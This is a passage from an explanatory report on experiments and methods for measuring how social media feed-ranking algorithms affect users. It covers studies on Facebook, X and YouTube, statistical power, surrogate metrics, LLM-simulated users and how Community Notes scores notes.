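| Posts in date order | −20% | Almost half as much uncivil content, about 70% more from untrustworthy sources | No significant change |
| No reshared posts | About −5% | Less political news, less from untrustworthy sources | No significant change |
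| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | No significant change | Like-minded sources down from 53.7% to 36.2% of views | No significant change |

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, tested a feed sorted by date. About 40,000 people volunteered across Facebook and Instagram, according to the news report *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023). Time spent fell by 10% on Instagram and by twice that on Facebook, and participants spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. The new Facebook feed was politer but less reliable, probably because the ranking it replaced scored posts for quality as well as engagement. Political knowledge and turnout didn't change significantly.

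In the second experiment, the control group spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average American user. The group without reshares spent 64% more, which is about 5% less time than the control group (1.64/1.73 = 0.95). Iyer also reports some evidence that participants without reshares knew less about the news; reshares had been bringing them accurate reports as well as false ones.

The third experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), included 23,377 users. Facebook lowered the ranking of all content from friends, groups and pages that shared the user's politics for a random half of them. More of the replacement content came from politically neutral sources than from opposing ones. When users in this half did see a like-minded post, they were more likely to engage with it than the control group was.

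Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes, including extremity and belief in false claims. They also tested subgroups, such as strong partisans and people with poor digital skills, and none of the 272 estimates was significant after correction for the number of tests.

One reason may be that politics is a small part of Facebook. The average participant saw 143 posts a day from like-minded sources in the control group and 92 in the treatment group. If about 7% of those posts were political, as in the median American user's feed, the experiment removed only three or four like-minded political posts a day. Participants still had television, friends and the rest of the internet.

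### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Most participants in the Facebook experiments had already spent years with its ranked feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, could study people who had been avoiding one. In 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed of accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that also added posts from other accounts. Without X's involvement, the researchers recruited 4,965 active American users, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

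The experiment tested the effect of switching the algorithm on for the about 1,200 participants who had been using the chronological feed beforehand, and of switching it off for the other 3,760 or so.

| Outcome, in SD | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
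| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |

After seven weeks with the algorithm on, about 25% of users considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off did not move views back. If it had reversed the effect of switching the algorithm on, views would have changed by about −0.12 SD, but the actual change was far from that.

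Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. They used a browser extension to save the first 100 posts in each feed. Political activists accounted for 27% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 22% in the chronological feed, while news outlets accounted for 11% and 27%. The algorithmic feed also had a somewhat larger share of conservative posts, and users who switched to it began to follow some of the conservative activists it showed them.

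Those accounts then appear in the chronological feed too, because it shows everyone the user follows. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who later turns the algorithm off therefore still sees posts from many of the accounts it led them to follow. This could also explain why the Facebook experiments found no political effect, since they mostly changed the order of posts for people who had chosen their friends and pages long before.

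This explanation is plausible but unproven. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and more educated than other users. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the result, but the two groups may also have differed in ways that the researchers couldn't measure. Democrats' views hardly changed. The direction of the shift may also be specific to X in 2023. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the algorithm promoted engaging posts that happened to be conservative. If he is right, the change in people's views was a by-product of a metric unrelated to politics.

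Affective polarisation may be harder to change than opinions about current events, but Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers shifted it by re-ranking hostile political posts on X.

### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Critics of YouTube have worried about filter bubbles, in which people mostly get videos that agree with what they have watched, and rabbit holes, in which the videos become steadily more extreme. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested both with 8,883 people on a website that imitated YouTube.

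In three of their four experiments, participants saw a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose each next video from four real YouTube recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. Some participants got two recommendations that took the same side as the video they had just watched, and others got three.

The slant changed what people watched. Liberal videos' share of what people chose rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 among conservatives. The average session lasted 23 minutes, and the slant increased viewing by 7.3 minutes in one group of moderates and reduced it by 4.9 in another. But people's opinions on the two policies barely moved. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the largest significant effect was 0.05, and most effects were indistinguishable from zero.

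In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed series of videos on the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The two series had similar effects on opinion. Liu and colleagues also found that YouTube's own recommendations after an extreme video tended to be slightly more moderate.

This is good evidence that one session with a slanted recommender doesn't radicalise most viewers. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of years of viewing, and the researchers say they could have missed a small group of very susceptible people. The supply of videos was also fixed, so creators couldn't respond by making more extreme ones.

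### Leaving a platform altogether

Leaving a platform is a much larger change than reordering its posts. Before the 2020 election, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users (*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, 2025). They offered 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for one. Because both groups were paid to take a break, the comparison measures the effect of five extra weeks away.

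Participants then reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. A combined index of these answers improved by 0.060 SD for Facebook and 0.041 SD for Instagram. The Facebook result is statistically solid, but the Instagram result could be due to chance, given how many outcomes the researchers tested. Business Today's *Switch off, feel better* (2026) reports that the researchers equate the result to about 3.8% more people saying they feel happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

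For comparison, Allcott and colleagues cite a review in which the average psychological intervention improved emotional state by 0.27 SD. Leaving Facebook improved it by a little over a fifth as much. But people who left Facebook spent most of the freed time on other phone apps, and those who left Instagram spent all of it that way. The experiment therefore compares Facebook and Instagram with other apps, and it can't show what would happen if people spent the time with friends.

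Other randomised studies have found similar effects. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports an experiment during the 2022 French presidential election. It combines its result with earlier ones and estimates that leaving Facebook improves well-being by 0.05 SD. It also finds that people who stay on Facebook learn more about politics.

The effects on politics are less consistent. Gauthier and colleagues note that leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation in a 2018 experiment. In the 2020 experiment, leaving lowered Trump's self-reported net vote among participants, but the result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

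Studies without random assignment can give much larger figures. In *Social media detox and youth mental health*, 295 of 373 young adults chose to take a week's break from social media, and their anxiety fell by 0.44 standard deviations and their depression by 0.37. People who volunteer for a break may expect it to help, and some would have felt better a week later anyway. Without a randomly assigned comparison group, it's impossible to tell how much of the improvement the break caused.

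### How to read a small effect

Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad attitudes, such as polarisation or well-being, by less than 0.05 standard deviations (SD) after one to six months. An improvement of 0.05 SD would move a person from the 50th percentile to the 52nd, which they would be unlikely to notice.

Small shifts can still matter when they reach many people. Suppose emotional state follows a bell curve and the worst-off 5% of people are in serious distress. If a platform lowered everyone's emotional state by 0.06 SD, that share would rise to about 5.65%. Among 100 million users, that is 650,000 more people in distress. A small average effect can also be concentrated in a few users, since an average of 0.05 SD could mean 0.5 SD for one user in ten and nothing for the others.

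Detecting such effects takes very large samples. An 80% chance of finding a real effect at the usual 5% significance level requires roughly 15.7/d² people in each of two equal groups, where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations.

| True effect | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.20 SD | 390 |
| 0.10 SD | 1,570 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,280 |
| 0.03 SD | 17,400 |
| 0.02 SD | 39,200 |

Researchers need fewer participants if they adjust for what they already know about them. Nyhan and colleagues had about 11,700 people per group but could detect a change in affective polarisation as small as 0.019 SD. Without the adjustment, this would have taken about 43,500 people per group. The adjustment worked because data collected before the election largely predicted people's attitudes after it.

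The X experiment's test of switching the algorithm on had only about 600 people per group. Without adjustment, that sample can reliably detect only effects above about 0.16 SD. Significant results from small samples also tend to be too large, because smaller estimates would not have reached significance. The true effect on political views could easily be smaller than the estimated 0.12 SD, and the researchers' 95% range runs from 0.04 to 0.21.

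A null result is informative only if the range of plausible effects around it is narrow. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on all eight attitudes they measured, but a smaller shift, such as 0.06 SD, would be compatible with some of their results and with the experiment on X.

Narrow outcomes are easier to change than broad ones. Participants in the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues said that platforms can reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but struggle to improve teenagers' general well-being. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of people comparing themselves unfavourably with others fell by 2%, but there was no effect on well-being.

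### What experiments on individuals miss

Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, argues that even a perfectly run version of the usual experiment would not test what critics of social media claim. Critics claim that teenagers' mental health has worsened because nearly all of them joined social media and used it for years. In the experiments, researchers typically ask adults who already use social media to stop for a few weeks, while everyone around them keeps using it.

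Quitting social media may not reverse the effects of joining it. A teenager who has learned to compare herself constantly with others may keep doing so during a three-week break. A longer break could have larger effects, or the effects could fade as the novelty wears off.

Felton puts most weight on how many people quit social media. He compares quitting alone to giving up smoking in a cramped, badly ventilated block of flats while the neighbours continue. The quitter still breathes their smoke, so benefits less than if the whole building had stopped. Similarly, a teenager who leaves social media may still see posts on friends' phones, pick up their anxiety, or find that those friends no longer meet in person.

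Suppose a pupil's own social media use lowers their well-being by 0.05 SD and their classmates' use lowers it by another 0.20 SD. Taking one pupil off social media would improve that pupil's well-being by 0.05 SD, but taking the whole school off would improve everyone's by 0.25 SD. If being the only one to leave also made the pupil feel excluded, an experiment that took one pupil off might find no benefit. American students' answers about leaving TikTok, described earlier, suggest that students do feel excluded when they leave on their own.

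An experiment can have a larger total effect on participants' friends than on the participants themselves. *Social influence and political mobilization* describes an experiment with 61 million Facebook users during the 2010 US congressional elections. A message encouraging people to vote led about 60,000 more of its recipients to do so. Another 280,000 people voted because a friend had received the message, so counting only the direct effect would have missed more than four-fifths of the additional votes.

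Like Facebook's holdout comparison, these experiments also miss most of any harm from changes in what publishers and politicians post.

### Overstated harms, or harms the experiments can't detect

The argument that people overstate the harms rests on consistently small effects. Researchers have reordered feeds, removed reshares, cut like-minded content by a third and slanted video recommendations, but these changes have rarely moved political attitudes by much. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* reports that political misinformation is a tiny part of what circulates on social media, and that Americans seldom share it. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* cites a 2019 study of more than 350,000 adolescents in which use of digital technology explained only 0.4% of the variation in their well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06.

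These results are strong evidence against the claim that a few weeks of a different feed would noticeably reduce polarisation. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that social media has changed politics or adolescence over 15 years, because none of the experiments compared a society that has social media with one that doesn't. Felton makes this argument without endorsing the long-run claim, and accepts that economic conditions may also have harmed teenagers' mental health.

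The closest evidence on mass adoption comes from Facebook's arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005, when many students at a college gained access together. Allcott and colleagues cite research that found this access worsened students' mental health. But Facebook had no news feed when the rollout began, so the finding is weak evidence about the effects of ranking.

A chapter in the World Happiness Report (2026) argues that seven lines of evidence show social media isn't reasonably safe for children and adolescents. They include surveys of parents and teachers, company documents, natural experiments and trials. Several of these can document harm to particular children without showing how much of the overall decline social media caused. Platformer similarly distinguishes whether social media is safe for teenagers from whether it measurably affects their average mental health, since a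 product can seriously harm a minority while barely changing the average.

Some newer trials assign pupils in whole groups, which should capture more of the effects friends have on one another. In Bradford, England, researchers plan to give half of the participating school year groups a daily limit on social media and a night-time curfew, according to the University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study*. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial*, lists anxiety among pupils aged 12 to 15 as the main outcome. Another trial, ISRCTN's *NOMO app and teenage social media use*, assigns entire schools in England and Wales to an app that rewards pupils for cutting their use together.

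These designs can be weakened if pupils ignore the limits or have friends in other year groups. They also need larger samples because pupils in the same year tend to resemble one another, and they can't capture changes that depend on a whole country's habits, such as news outlets publishing more negative stories because those are the ones people share.

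## Predicting long-run effects from short tests

Companies usually decide whether to launch a ranking change after a week or two of testing, before many of its effects have appeared. They can test for longer, but when that is impractical, researchers try to predict the later effects from early measurements or from a model of the whole system.

### Effects that change sign

In the Facebook test described earlier, users whose feeds had fewer quality scores were more active after one month but less active after two years. The scores against clickbait and "ad farms", websites that exist mainly to show advertisements, mattered most. Cunningham and colleagues take the two-year result from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz and don't say how large the fall was.

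When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, the effect on watch time also changed sign, from a 0.5% loss at three weeks to a gain by three months. A team that judged the change at three weeks would probably have cancelled it. YouTube's own account omits the early drop and reports a 0.5% rise over two and a half months. YouTube had accepted a much larger early loss in 2012, when adding watch time to its ranking immediately cut views by 20%.

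Holdouts need few assumptions because they measure long-run effects directly. But the results may come years after the decision, and a holdout that skips many changes at once can't show which ones helped or hurt.

It also leaves some people with a worse product. Meta leaves a small sample of rule-breaking posts up for a while to measure what enforcement achieves. Meta's *Integrity holdouts* puts the maximum delay at 7 days, while a version updated in March 2026 puts it at 28. Meta never delays action on the most severe violations, such as images of child exploitation. Since a typical Facebook post gets half its engagement within three hours, even a 7-day delay lets most of the audience see the post.

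### Advertisements that people learn to ignore

Running a test for longer doesn't by itself show how users have changed. Google faced this problem when it studied ad blindness, in which people who have seen many poor ads become less likely to click on any. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how Google's search-advertising group measured this effect.

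Suppose one group of users sees extra advertisements and clicks on 10% more of them than a control group does on the first day, but only 6% more on day 90. If the direct effect of the extra advertisements is still 10%, these users have become about 4% less willing to click. But that effect can change with the season or with other updates to the system. If it had grown to 12% by day 90, their willingness to click would have fallen by 5.4% (1.06/1.12 = 0.946). Hohnhold and colleagues found it practically impossible to correct for such shifts by statistical modelling, because even a small one can hide what users have learned.

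Instead, they showed both groups the same advertisements for a while after the test, so any difference in clicks must come from what the groups saw during the test. In the example, the group that had seen extra advertisements would now click 5.4% less than the control group.

This gives no result until the test is over, typically after about three months. To track users' learning during the test, Google also shows the extra advertisements each day to a new random set of users who have almost always had the normal page. These users and the long-term test group see the same number of advertisements that day but have different histories. Across ten changes that Google tested, users' willingness to click changed quickly at first and then levelled off, roughly following exponential curves with the same learning rate.

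This kind of curve could explain why effects change sign. Suppose a platform demotes clickbait and immediately loses 1% of its views. As users come to trust the feed, they return more often, which eventually adds 2%. About 63% of that gain arrives in the first 60 days.

| Day | Immediate effect | Learned effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0% | 0 | −1.0% |
| 14 | −1.0% | +0.4% | −0.6% |
| 42 | −1.0% | +1.0% | 0 |
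| 90 | −1.0% | +1.6% | +0.6% |
| 365 | −1.0% | +2.0% | +1.0% |

If the team knows the learning rate and can isolate the learned effect, it can estimate the final effect without waiting a year. About 21% of the learning has happened by day 14, so dividing the learned effect measured that day by 0.21 gives the final 2%. The division also multiplies any measurement error by nearly five, and a learning rate estimated from advertisements may not apply to clickbait.

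Google later built a model that predicts long-run changes from short-run measurements. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, report that users' willingness to click depended on the quality of the ads they had already seen or clicked, meaning the relevance of the ad and the quality of the page it linked to. The model covered a fairly wide range of changes to the ad system but not changes to page design, which were much harder to predict.

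In 2011, Google used these results to change the auction that decides which ads appear, so that it accounts for the long-run effect of showing each one. Google also used them to cut advertising on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which the team says was good for both users and the business.

### The surrogate index

Google's model resembles a more general method that the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and Guido Imbens and the statistician Hyunseung Kang set out in *The Surrogate Index* (2019). A surrogate is a short-term measure used to predict a long-term effect. The method combines several surrogates into one prediction:

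1. Analysts collect past records that contain both the short-term measures and the long-term outcome for the same people.
2. They fit a model that predicts the outcome from the short-term measures. Its prediction for a person is that person's surrogate index.
3. They run a short experiment and record the same short-term measures in the treatment and control groups.
4. They calculate everyone's index and subtract the control group's average from the treatment group's. The difference is the estimated long-term effect.

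The key assumption is that the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the surrogates. Among people with the same surrogate values, knowing who received the treatment must not improve the prediction of the outcome. The relationship between the surrogates and the outcome must also be the same in the experiment as in the past records. It may not be if the records cover adults and the experiment covers teenagers.

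For example, an app's developers may want to know whether new notifications will keep people using it for a year. As a surrogate, they measure whether someone visits often in the first two weeks. In past records, 80% of frequent visitors and 40% of other users were still active a year later. The notifications raise the share of frequent visitors from 50% to 60%, so the index predicts that one-year retention will rise from 60% to 64%.

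But suppose the notifications bring people back by hinting at messages that don't exist, and this drives some users away over the following months.

| | Control group | Notifications, predicted | Notifications, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent visitors in the first two weeks | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Frequent visitors still active after a year | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Other users still active after a year | 40% | 40% | 35% |
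| All users still active after a year | 60% | 64% | 56% |

The index predicts a gain of 4 points, but the app loses 4. A larger test would only make the same wrong prediction more precise. The analysts could improve the prediction by adding a surrogate that measures the annoyance, such as how many people turn off notifications, but they would have to think of it beforehand.

When the assumption holds, the method can save years. Athey and colleagues applied it to a job-training programme in California and found that employment in the first year and a half was enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years. This case is favourable because the surrogate and the outcome are both employment, measured over different periods, whereas a click is much further removed from knowledge or trust.

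### Choosing proxies from past experiments

A surrogate index usually learns from differences between people, which can mislead. Keen users click more and also stay longer, but that doesn't mean a change that produces more clicks will make anyone stay. A company that has run many experiments can instead check which short-term effects went with which long-term effects. Suppose it has followed four earlier launches for six months:

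| Launch | Early change in clicks | Early change in bookmarks | Change in retention after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3.0% | −1.0% | −0.3% |
| B | +1.0% | +2.0% | +0.4% |
| C | −1.0% | +1.0% | +0.2% |
| D | +2.0% | −0.5% | −0.1% |

Clicks gave the right direction for one launch in four, and bookmarks for all four, so bookmarks look like the better proxy.

Results from real experiments are noisy. If chance puts slightly keener users in the treatment group, both clicks and retention will look better even when the change did nothing. This can make clicks appear to predict retention across many small experiments. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, estimate the noise in each past result and remove it before combining several metrics into a proxy. They find that the best combination depends on the size of the new test. A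 steady metric can be more useful in a small test than one that tracks the long-run goal closely but fluctuates a lot. Those fluctuations average out in a very large test, so the metric closer to the goal deserves more weight.

Even Google had few long-term studies to learn from. Analysts normally check a model by fitting it to some of the data and testing it on the rest. But several of Google's studies tested similar changes, so a careless split would put similar studies in both parts and make the model look more accurate than it was. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore kept related studies together and preferred simple models that people could interpret.

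Little public evidence shows which proxies work for feeds. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their models that predict survey answers correlated with long-term retention. Others reported no such correlation, and the result depended on the survey's wording and how the platform defined retention. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this question.

A good proxy can also become less reliable over time. The bookmark figures were collected when nobody was trying to raise bookmarks. Once a team needs more of them to get a launch approved, it may add prompts that produce bookmarks people never open. Companies would have to keep running some long tests to notice the change.

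### Drawing the whole system

All of these methods predict the later effects of a particular change, so they can miss a feedback loop that nobody has thought to measure. Ionescu and colleagues propose that designers draw a data-flow diagram, with rectangles for people and organisations, circles for tools, and arrows for the data that passes between them. A feedback loop appears as a closed circuit.

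In the school-choice example described earlier, pupils' past results shape the predictions, which influence families' preferences, which in turn affect the next round of results. Schools are also part of this loop because they help produce the results, so a designer might ask how a school could exploit the software.

The diagram would come with a dated log of changes. For Boston, the log would list the method of assigning pupils adopted in 1999, its replacement in 2005 and a further change in 2013. An analyst could then tell which version an old study examined and whether its findings still apply. The log would also include the reasons for each change. Boston dropped its first method because families could gain by misreporting their preferences, and the same concern was later a reason for choosing the replacement method in Chile.

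Ionescu and colleagues call the loop "glaringly obvious" in the diagram, but Ionescu already knew about the loop from earlier research when they drew the diagram. They haven't tested whether designers who draw such diagrams discover problems sooner. A diagram also doesn't show how strong a loop is. To find out, they suggest writing each part as a computer program and simulating the whole system, then changing the assignment method or the accuracy of the predictions to see how pupils fare.

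*Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) presents a very simple simulation of this kind. Each user is linked to several others and either cooperates with or exploits them. A user who is unhappy with an exploitative partner can ask the recommender for a new one. The simulation measures engagement by the number of these requests and social good by the share of users who end up cooperating.

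A recommender can increase engagement in this world by suggesting bad partners, because dissatisfied users soon ask again. Recommenders trained to maximise requests left few cooperators in every setting except one, where about half of users cooperated. Pairing cooperators with cooperators and exploiters with exploiters produced less cooperation than recommending partners at random. Carvalho suspects that separating the two groups leaves exploiters with fewer cooperators to imitate.

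Carvalho also let users switch recommenders by copying their neighbours. When a tenth of users started with a recommender that suggested only cooperators, it spread to more than half of all users. This result supports competition as a remedy only under the model's assumptions. The model counts dissatisfaction as engagement, which largely builds in a conflict between engagement and social good.

### Simulated users

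Language models can simulate users more realistically. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 13,835 users, each with an age, a gender and a level of education. At each of 20 steps, every user received 40 real tweets and chose which to like, comment on or repost, and whom to follow. All the users ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. The researchers tested four ways of getting the users to engage with reliable news.

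| Change to the feed | News as a share of all engagement |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added | 7.6% |
| Four news posts added | 12.0% |
| Two added, shown as if from celebrities | 15.0% |
| Two added and moved to the top | 40.8% |

Li and colleagues checked the results against an experiment on real YouTube users. There, raising the share of news in people's recommendations by 12.0 percentage points raised the share of news in what they watched by 16.3 points, or 1.36 points for each point of exposure. For the simulated users, this ratio was 1.33 with two added posts and 1.11 with four.

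These figures are close, but the studies measured different behaviour on different platforms, and the raw effects differed in size. The comparison also covers only the added posts. Nobody has tested the largest effect, from moving news to the top, against a matching human experiment, and there is reason to doubt its size. In the unmodified feed, 70% of the simulated users' engagement went to the first three of the 40 posts. People favour the top of a feed too, but they scroll through it, whereas a language model receives all 40 posts as one long text and may give too much weight to the beginning.

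Li and colleagues recommend using such simulations to choose which ideas to test on people, which is sensible. The simulations are much less suitable for predicting long-run effects, because the simulated feeds didn't adapt to what users did and no publisher changed what it posted. The test therefore left out the feedback loops that make long-run effects hard to predict.

### When the harmful feed also keeps its users

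Most of these methods predict retention or revenue. Those predictions can expose clickbait, because it eventually drives people away, but some harmful content doesn't. Cunningham, who has worked as a data scientist at Meta and Twitter, writes in *Ranking by Engagement* that hate speech, partisan attacks and nudity often attract users and keep them. Cunningham presents this as an observation and gives no figures. If this is right, even a perfect two-year forecast of retention would give a platform reason to show more hate speech.

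YouTube disagrees, at least about "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. It says most viewers don't want such videos and it has seen no evidence that they are more engaging on average. For example, it notes that videos claiming the Earth is flat get far fewer views each than videos saying it is round. But YouTube has demoted borderline videos since 2019, which may have reduced their views. The experiment described earlier that hid toxic posts on three platforms fits Cunningham's account better, since people who saw fewer toxic posts spent less time on the platforms. But it lasted only six weeks, so it can't rule out a later recovery like the one at YouTube.

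Companies can choose to measure other outcomes in long tests. For years, Facebook showed no advertisements in the feeds of a random group of users. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) used this group to measure how much people value Facebook, giving participants a financial reason to answer honestly. Among 53,083 users, those with and without advertisements in their feeds did not differ significantly in how much they valued it.

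This measure is closer to users' welfare than a count of visits, but it still reflects how much each person values the platform while everyone else stays on it. By this measure, the American students described earlier benefited greatly from TikTok, even though they would have paid for everyone to leave it.

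## Ranking for something other than engagement

Better forecasts help a platform decide whether to launch a ranking change, but they don't determine what the ranking should aim for. A platform can also change that aim by adding terms to the value model that measure a post's quality, users' own judgments, or approval across political divides. Each term is another proxy metric, so it can fail in the same ways as engagement.

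### Quality scores and predicted survey answers

A quality score rates a post regardless of who sees it. Cunningham and colleagues describe scores from paid raters, classifiers and simple rules. For instance, LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice", and Facebook has used a score based on how much traffic a website gets from elsewhere on the web.

Suppose post A has a predicted engagement of 0.35 and a quality score of 0.2, while post B has 0.28 and 0.8. Ranking by engagement alone puts A first. If the platform adds quality with a weight of 0.2, A scores 0.39 and B scores 0.44, so B ranks first. The weight sets how much predicted engagement the platform will give up for higher quality.

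Most platforms accept that tradeoff to some extent. Participants in the workshop generally believed that many quality scores raise retention in the long run, and Facebook's two-year test without some of them suggests the same. The scores also help explain why sorting by date doesn't improve the quality of a feed. Twitter's chronological feed had about an 8% higher rate of "marginally abusive" posts than its ranked feed, which included quality terms.

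Ranking formulas can also include predicted survey answers. In 2020 Facebook tried ranking political posts partly by whether it predicted users would call them "worth your time". Views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test, although the question didn't mention accuracy.

More recently, Meta added a survey-based term to the ranking of Reels, Facebook's short videos. According to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026), Meta asks randomly chosen viewers to rate from 1 to 5 how closely a video fits their interests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports gains in engagement, retention and satisfaction. But this is an easy case, because a video that matches someone's interests usually serves both the viewer and the company. The survey doesn't measure effects on other people,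 and like all such surveys, it is sensitive to wording.

### Controls that few people use

Platforms could let users set the goal, with buttons such as "see less like this" or a choice of feeds. At a 2020 workshop described in Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, people who run recommenders said that only 1% or 2% of users ever adjust a control. One platform at a later workshop had increased use of its controls by up to ten times, through changes such as making them easier to find. Even a tenfold increase from 2% would leave 80% of users on the default settings.

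An internal Meta document from 2021 shows how much the default matters. When users had to choose to hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% did so, but 35% left the numbers hidden when that was the default. Someone could cite either figure as evidence of what users want, even though the second is almost 50 times the first.

The few people who do use controls can still help improve everyone's feed. On Facebook, negative feedback was about 0.5% as common as positive reactions. But when the company used it to predict which posts people would dislike, "worth your time" answers improved by 3.3% and "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%. People also report or block posts to reduce their opponents' reach, so some platforms limit how much these signals count, and some have explored giving each user a trust score.

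### Showing a wider mix

A count of clicks or plays records whether a person chose something, but not how much it was worth to them. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) presents a model in which this limitation alone can leave users much worse off, even if they always choose what is best for them.

In the model, the platform recommends two items at a time, and the user picks one or does something else. Popular items are worth 1 on average to everyone. Niche items are worth −1 to most people but a lot to a few enthusiasts. If 1% of users are enthusiasts, for example, niche items are worth 99 to each of them, which makes the average zero.

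A user who sees two popular items has an 84% chance of picking one. If the platform replaces one of them with a niche item, that chance falls to 76% for most people. When few enough users would love niche items, the platform gets the most engagement by never showing any, so it never learns who those users are.

Besbes and colleagues propose starting with one popular item and one niche item, then returning to two popular items once the user's choices suggest no taste for the niche. When niche enthusiasts are very rare, one refusal of the niche item is enough to switch back, and 91% of other users refuse it the first time. How much engagement this loses depends on how much the platform values future visits.

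| Value of the next visit relative to this one | Change in engagement | Change in value to users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

In the example where 1% of users are enthusiasts, identifying them raises their chance of picking something from 84% to nearly 100%, which adds less than 0.2 percentage points to average engagement. But it also raises the value of each of their visits from about 1.9 to 99, which increases the average value across all users by about half.

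All of that average gain goes to the enthusiasts, and everyone else loses slightly. The model also leaves out bait, since nobody in it regrets the item they pick. It fits a catalogue of films or music better than a feed full of political arguments.

### How Community Notes scores a note

Bridging-based ranking favours items that win approval from people who usually disagree. In a 2020 Facebook study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, posts that engaged a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality than those that engaged a uniform one. This gives some reason to expect bridging-based ranking to work.

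The best-known example is Community Notes on X. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, other volunteers rate the notes, and X shows the public only those that pass. Notes used to need only a simple majority. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), X switched to a bridging formula on 28 February 2022, when it told contributors in a banner that majority rule had ended.

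The scoring works as follows:

1. Contributors rate a note "not helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "helpful". The software records these ratings as 0, 0.5 and 1, as *Community Notes by X* explains.
2. The software fits a model that predicts the rating that each user u gives each note n.
3. X shows the note if one term of the model, the note's own helpfulness, is high enough. The usual threshold has been about 0.40.

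The model is:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the general tendency of contributors to rate notes as helpful.
- i_u is the leniency of this particular contributor.
- f_u and f_n are the positions of the contributor and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.
- i_n is the helpfulness that remains after the other terms have explained what they can.

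The software infers positions from who tends to agree with whom, without labels for who is on the left or the right. It chooses the values that minimize the squared errors plus a penalty for large values. The penalty on μ, i_u and i_n is five times the penalty on the positions (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026, *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*). The model therefore uses viewpoint to explain ratings wherever it can, and i_n is high only when contributors with different viewpoints like the note.

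Suppose 80 contributors on the left and 20 on the right rate two notes. This example simplifies the arithmetic by setting μ to 0.2, treating everyone as equally lenient, placing the two sides at −1 and +1, and ignoring the penalties.

| | Average rating, left | Average rating, right | Average of all ratings | Helpfulness (i_n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| Note B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.55 |

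Note A has the higher average, but only note B passes the threshold. The larger group can't push a note through by numbers alone.

This protection covers only one kind of disagreement. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X still places each person on a single scale to avoid mistaking noise for patterns, though it expects to add more dimensions as its data grow. If contributors disagree about a note for a reason unrelated to that scale, such as which country they live in, the model can count a majority as broad agreement.

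### Few notes appear, and many disappear

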